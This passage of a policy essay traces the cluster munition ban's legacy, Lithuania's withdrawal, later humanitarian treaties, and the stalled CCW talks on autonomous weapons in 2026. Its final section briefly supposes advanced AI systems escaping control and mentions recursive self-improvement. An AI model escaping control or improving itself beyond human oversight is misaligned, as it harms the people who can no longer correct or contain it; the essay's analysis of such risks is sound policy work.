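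These are minimum figures, because the Monitor can count only casualties that someone has recorded and linked to a cluster munition. Loren Persi, who leads the team behind the report, told journalists that the high numbers in Syria and Yemen emerged only years later (Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025)). The 2025 data probably have similar gaps. All 946 recorded attack casualties were in Ukraine and Myanmar, so the total includes nobody hit during the Thai attacks on Cambodia. Heng Ratana says those attacks directly affected soldiers, police and civilian targets, so either the Monitor missed casualties there or the Cambodian account overstates the harm.

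Campaigners widely report that 87% of the casualties were civilians. Handicap International explains that this share covers only people whose status was documented. Armies seldom publish their losses by type of weapon, so the true share of soldiers may be higher. The yearly casualty total is also a poor measure of how well the treaty works, because it depends mainly on how the war in Ukraine is fought and recorded.

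### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania passed a law in July 2024 approving its withdrawal from the CCM, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government cited national security. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, then defence minister, argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. The treaty's exit clause gave Lithuania a reason to act early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war by then remains bound until the fighting ends.

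If the stigma attached to cluster munitions is strong, leaving the convention should damage a state's standing. Other members urged Lithuania to reconsider in September 2024, but it accepted the criticism and left. On the day the withdrawal took effect, the ICRC expressed deep regret and noted that no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. It warned that abandoning agreed limits on national security grounds would undermine international humanitarian law, because these limits are meant for times of danger.

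Five countries near Russia have also left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the Russian threat. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal during the war because that treaty has a similar exit clause. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters that Norway regretted Finland's decision and that weaker commitments would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

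Of the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty, only Lithuania had joined the CCM. The other four had never given up the option of using cluster munitions. The CCM's single departure therefore does not show that the stigma against cluster munitions is stronger than the one against mines.

The CCM's members responded collectively to Lithuania's withdrawal at their review conference in Vientiane in September 2026. A July draft of the conference's declaration, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), expressed deep regret at the withdrawal and concern that it might set a precedent, while describing it as an exercise of national sovereignty. In the draft, members also promised to work together to prevent further departures. Heng Ratana said afterwards that the conference had condemned any use of cluster munitions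 by any party under any circumstances. The conference also agreed a five-year action plan. According to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026), the plan includes stronger environmental commitments on clearance and risk education. The conference could not bind states outside the treaty. No other member had withdrawn by then, but few of them face a threat comparable to Lithuania's.

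### Three later agreements

By the time of the CCM, campaigners called this approach humanitarian disarmament, which means limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people, with NGOs and survivors taking part. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018) traces how later campaigns adopted the approach.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 followed a decade of lobbying by Control Arms, an NGO coalition that made the same humanitarian argument but sought rules for arms exports instead of a ban. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The treaty prohibits states from exporting weapons that they know would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and requires them to assess the risks of other exports. Britain, France and Germany joined, as did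 China in 2020. The United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia never signed, so two of the largest exporters are not bound.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons followed the model more closely. Beatrice Fihn, then director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said at a Harvard event in 2018 that her coalition had modelled its work largely on the landmine campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the weapons' humanitarian consequences, and states then negotiated the treaty at the UN under rules that gave none of them a veto. It bans nuclear weapons completely and includes duties to help victims and repair environmental damage. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, and the treaty has not led any of them to give up their weapons, as the CCM did with some owners of cluster munitions. Fihn argued that the treaty could still have an indirect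 effect by encouraging banks to stop investing in producers.

Campaigners accepted a declaration with no legal force on explosive weapons in populated areas in 2022. The International Network on Explosive Weapons, an NGO coalition formed in 2011, publicised the harm to civilians, and Ireland led the talks. More than 80 states endorsed the declaration when it opened, including Britain, France and the United States, but China, India, Israel and Russia did not. The declaration leaves commanders wide discretion, because it commits armed forces to restrict or refrain from using such weapons in towns and cities "as appropriate" where they may be expected to harm civilians.

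The method has therefore been better at producing agreements than at binding the states that matter most. The United States stayed out of both weapons bans but endorsed the declaration, which committed it to much less. Four agreements are too few to establish a rule, but campaigners have repeatedly had to choose between a strong text and the participation of major military powers.

### Does banning one weapon excuse the rest?

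Some scholars doubt that even a successful ban is entirely good. Neil Cooper argued in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2011 that campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions stigmatize a few weapons and make the rest of modern warfare look more acceptable by comparison. On this view, bans mainly cover low-technology weapons that major powers can do without, while the precision weapons of rich states gain legitimacy.

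The CCM partly supports this criticism, since many armies already doubted that cluster munitions were useful and the treaty exempts sensor-fuzed weapons, which few countries have the industry to build. But the ban covers more than crude weapons that only poor states wanted. It includes the M85, which has a reputation for reliability, and a version of the American ATACMS ballistic missile that carries 950 submunitions.

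Margarita Petrova, writing in the *Review of International Studies* in 2018, takes a more positive view of NGOs' influence, arguing that they hold governments to the humanitarian standards those governments already profess and can use one success to challenge other military practices. The campaign on explosive weapons in populated areas supports her account, because it challenged the use of ordinary bombs and shells, including the precision-guided ones that Cooper expected bans to legitimise. The weak declaration that followed shows that governments were much less willing to accept limits on weapons they rely on.

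The two sides could also interpret a change in weaponry differently. The United States has replaced the submunitions in one of its artillery rockets with a warhead that scatters tungsten fragments. The new warhead leaves no duds for a child to pick up, but it still hits people across a wide area. Finding out whether armies fire such replacements more freely because they are not cluster munitions would require records of use and harm, which governments seldom collect.

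## Does the method carry over to autonomous weapons and AI?

Campaigners began applying the method to autonomous weapons within five years of the Dublin conference. Ten NGOs formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and launched it in 2013. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) traces its leadership to the landmine campaign, which Jody Williams had run and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch had helped to lead. Veterans of the cluster munition talks also helped plan its strategy, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020). By May 2020 the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

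Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the UN on 30 May 2013, five years to the day after states adopted the CCM. He asked governments to suspend the weapons' development and use. States party to the CCW took up the issue in 2014 and have discussed it ever since.

### Meaningful human control

The NGO Article 36 supplied the central idea of the campaign on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control". Some early discussion in the CCW was about whether machines could have cognition or free will. The phrase shifted attention to what a person must still do when a weapon selects and attacks a target. In the version that Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots support, people must be able to understand and predict how the system will behave, and it may operate only for a limited time and in a limited area. The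 treaty they support would ban autonomous weapons that cannot meet this standard and regulate the rest. Many NGOs, the ICRC and some governments also want to ban systems that target people.

Requiring human control would resemble the reversed burden of proof in the cluster munition talks, because a general rule would cover the whole class of weapons and a state would have to show that its own weapon complied. But the evidence would be very different, because human control depends on how an armed force uses a weapon. Anyone with the technical data can check a shell against the CCM by counting and weighing its submunitions, but the same drone might comply during ten minutes over open sea and fail during a day over a town.

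Horowitz and Macdonald object that the phrase "meaningful human control" only moves the dispute from the definition of an autonomous weapon to the definition of "meaningful". States agreed to ban landmines before settling exactly what a landmine was, but Horowitz and Macdonald doubt this could happen with autonomous weapons, because the category is potentially so broad. The phrase also doesn't change the rules of negotiation. In the CCW, unlike in Dublin, a state can block a standard of human control it dislikes.

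### The case for leaving the CCW

The best argument for copying the Oslo Process is therefore its procedure. Docherty, writing in Just Security (2023), lists four advantages the process had over the CCW: a common goal from the start, a deadline, the option of a vote, and a real role for NGOs and survivors.

The CCW's recent record supports this diagnosis. In March 2022 Russia, whose delegates said they could not travel to Geneva because of sanctions, held up the agenda for two of the five days available. That July, Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on a draft report. In May 2023, after negotiating past midnight, the group concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with IHL. Docherty pointed out that this amounts to saying it is unlawful to use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully.

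Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) had already urged governments to leave the CCW, either for an independent process or for the UN General Assembly, where states had negotiated the nuclear ban treaty. Human Rights Watch expected the CCW to produce a voluntary commitment at best. It published the report with the Harvard clinic where Docherty teaches, so these are effectively the same argument, made by people who helped run the Oslo Process.

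If the talks moved, Russia and the United States would probably drop out. Docherty answers that stigma also restrains states outside a treaty. She pointed out that the United States had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in Yemen, and that NATO members had refused to send them to Ukraine. That refusal ended within two months, when the United States began sending them. The limited American use is better evidence, although it may partly reflect doubts about the weapon's usefulness.

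Stigma also requires outsiders to recognise a violation. In Mali, photographs of submunitions and part of a bomb were enough to identify the weapon. Rosert and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon may look no different from a remotely operated one. Wreckage would then rarely show whether a human had chosen the target, so a government accused of breaking the rule could plausibly deny it.

### What Rosert and Sauer found

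Rosert and Sauer, political scientists at German universities, compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They looked at how campaigners described each weapon, whom they mobilised and which forum they chose. Sauer is sympathetic to the campaign they criticise, as he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped to raise the alarm about autonomous weapons.

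Blinding lasers are the more encouraging precedent, since states banned them in 1995, before armies had brought them into general use. States agreed the ban inside the CCW, without a mass campaign. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and the United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for it. The case for a ban was easy to grasp because everyone can imagine going blind. The ban was also narrow. The United States and Britain insisted that it cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which left armies free to use lasers for purposes such as range-finding.

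Landmine campaigners had photographs of people who had lost limbs, data from field hospitals, and studies that cast doubt on the mines' military value. Stop Killer Robots built a similar coalition and worked just as hard to educate diplomats. Rosert and Sauer see both as strengths but think the campaign borrowed the wrong argument. The claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers copies the case against mines and cluster munitions, but better technology could make it obsolete. The name "killer robots" attracts the press but makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which helps governments argue that rules are premature.

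They recommend three changes:

- The campaign should argue mainly that leaving a decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity, an objection that does not weaken as the machines become more accurate.
- It should ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a category of weapon.
- It should press the CCW to take decisions by majority vote, because consensus there is a tradition and the convention does not require it.

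The campaign had already moved towards the second proposal in 2019. The third conflicts with Docherty's advice to leave. Rosert and Sauer thought a separate process would fail because only 30 states then backed a binding agreement and no government had taken the lead, as Canada did on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. They acknowledge that their comparison of three cases cannot show which factors matter most or which combination would be enough.

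### How the differences have held up

Horowitz and Macdonald predicted in 2017 that a lack of casualties would make it hard to build public support, but polls suggest otherwise. A survey for the Future of Life Institute found in October 2026 that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute is a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, but earlier Ipsos polling in 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons. Answering a poll takes little effort, though, and governments have not yet faced the kind of pressure that followed the war in Lebanon.

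There is still little evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. Campaigners believe armed forces have tested or used them in Ukraine and Gaza. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists believe drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely deployed. More use would not necessarily produce better data. The M85 researchers could count duds in a field, and landmines cause a recognisable injury, but someone hit by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone hit by a piloted one. Investigators would need the attacker's records to tell the two apart.

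Autonomous weapons remain hard to define because engineers can add autonomy to almost any system, and operators can switch it on for some tasks and off for others. Rosert and Sauer classify an existing weapon, the Harpy, as fully autonomous. It is a munition that loiters over an area until it finds a target. The CCM exempts some munitions partly because their sensors find a target after firing, so a broad definition of an autonomous weapon could cover munitions that the CCM allows.

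Diplomats have made some progress by focusing on what a weapon does. In September 2026, a CCW expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement, but diplomats have not yet had to decide which weapons would be illegal.

Military value is a more serious obstacle, and it has grown. By 2008 many armies doubted that they needed cluster munitions. But autonomous systems can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and a state that gave them up would worry about rivals that had not. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States all resisted binding rules in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’*). Britain and Japan had also resisted a broad ban on cluster munitions before giving way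 in Dublin, but they have much less reason to think autonomous weapons are outdated.

Nobody has yet tested whether a treaty on autonomous weapons could be verified. CCM members had physical stockpiles to destroy, which others could count. A rule on human control would leave most of the hardware in place, and compliance would depend on software that a government could change after an inspection. Much of the underlying technology is also civilian, so states could not ban its production as they did with submunitions.

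### Geneva, November 2026

Human Rights Watch had earlier called for leaving the CCW, but it backed one more attempt there. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it argued that the expert group's September report, though weaker than the discussions behind it, was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

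On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. The margin overstates support for a treaty, because the text asked for "an instrument" without saying that it should be binding. Of the six governments that the EU diplomats named as resisting binding rules, only Israel and the United States voted against the resolution. The campaign's own count during the November conference is a better measure. It listed 98 states as supporting a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

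The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. Delegates continued informally to get around Russia's veto, but Russia kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, but the conference president also confirmed that some countries had refused the word "negotiate".

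| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Peru's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
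| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last of these exchanges. The governments that wanted a treaty had given ground throughout the night. They feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The expert group will now report in 2028, and any state can still prevent the result from becoming binding.

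Officials defended the decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, although she accepted that others might see the glass as half empty. Julien Thöni, the conference president, told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) thought it better than nothing. But under the CCW's 2021 mandate, experts already had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". After five years of work, the decision replaced "possible measures" with "an instrument", which implies a single document but leaves open whether it would be legally binding.

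Support for binding rules was far broader than in 2006, when only 26 states backed a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. Many of the same governments were involved. Of the seven members of the group that organised the Oslo Process, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand co-sponsored the October proposal, and Peru drafted the alternative. The other two were Norway, which called for a strong mandate, and the Holy See, whose head, Pope Leo XIV, supported binding rules. Rosert and Sauer put the critical mass at about a third of all states, so their objection about numbers is now much weaker.

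Their point about leadership still holds. In 2006 Norway announced new talks on the last day of the failed conference. In 2026 the calls to move talks elsewhere came from campaigners, as in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), and no government appears to have offered to host them in the days that followed. The compromise also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, so a breakaway process could not count on either country joining at the start.

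### Limits on AI beyond weapons

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI in general as well as on weapons. It led the effort to make *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film about autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). In a statement after the Geneva conference, it cited the history of disarmament to argue that states can agree on new law even when relations between them are bad. Other campaigners want international red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that every government would prohibit. These efforts can borrow some useful methods from the weapons campaigns, but those campaigns are a poor guide to the kind of treaty AI would need.

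Coalitions are the easiest part of the method to copy. AI campaigners can bring together scientists, religious leaders and sympathetic governments, much as Stop Killer Robots has done. Framing is risky because, as Rosert and Sauer pointed out, a vivid warning about a future machine attracts attention but also makes the danger seem distant.

Placing the burden of proof on developers may work better for civilian AI than it has for weapons. Under the 2012 article's comparison with medicines, a company would have to show that a system is safe enough to release. A civilian AI system can harm people in the country that licenses it, which gives governments the motive that Moyes and Nash found missing for weapons. A country could also adopt this rule for its own market without waiting for a treaty.

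An AI treaty without the leading developers' home states would achieve much less than the CCM has. Each country that destroyed its cluster munitions removed a source of harm, whether or not the United States did the same. A limit on the most advanced AI would matter mainly in the few countries where companies build it. If those countries stayed out, the members would give up systems they could not make and would still be exposed to any that escaped control or spread across borders.

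Timing is also a problem. The CCM came after decades of attacks but could still prevent later ones. Collingridge's dilemma is worse when the feared harm is a single disaster that would be hard to reverse, because the disaster itself might provide the first conclusive data. Smaller incidents and tests could provide earlier warnings, but developers hold much of that information, just as armies hold much of the information about their weapons.

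The ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent than the ban on cluster munitions for a prohibition that has to come before the harm. It dealt with one specific injury and left most uses of lasers alone. It also had American support, whereas the United States voted in October 2026 against even asking for negotiations on autonomous weapons.
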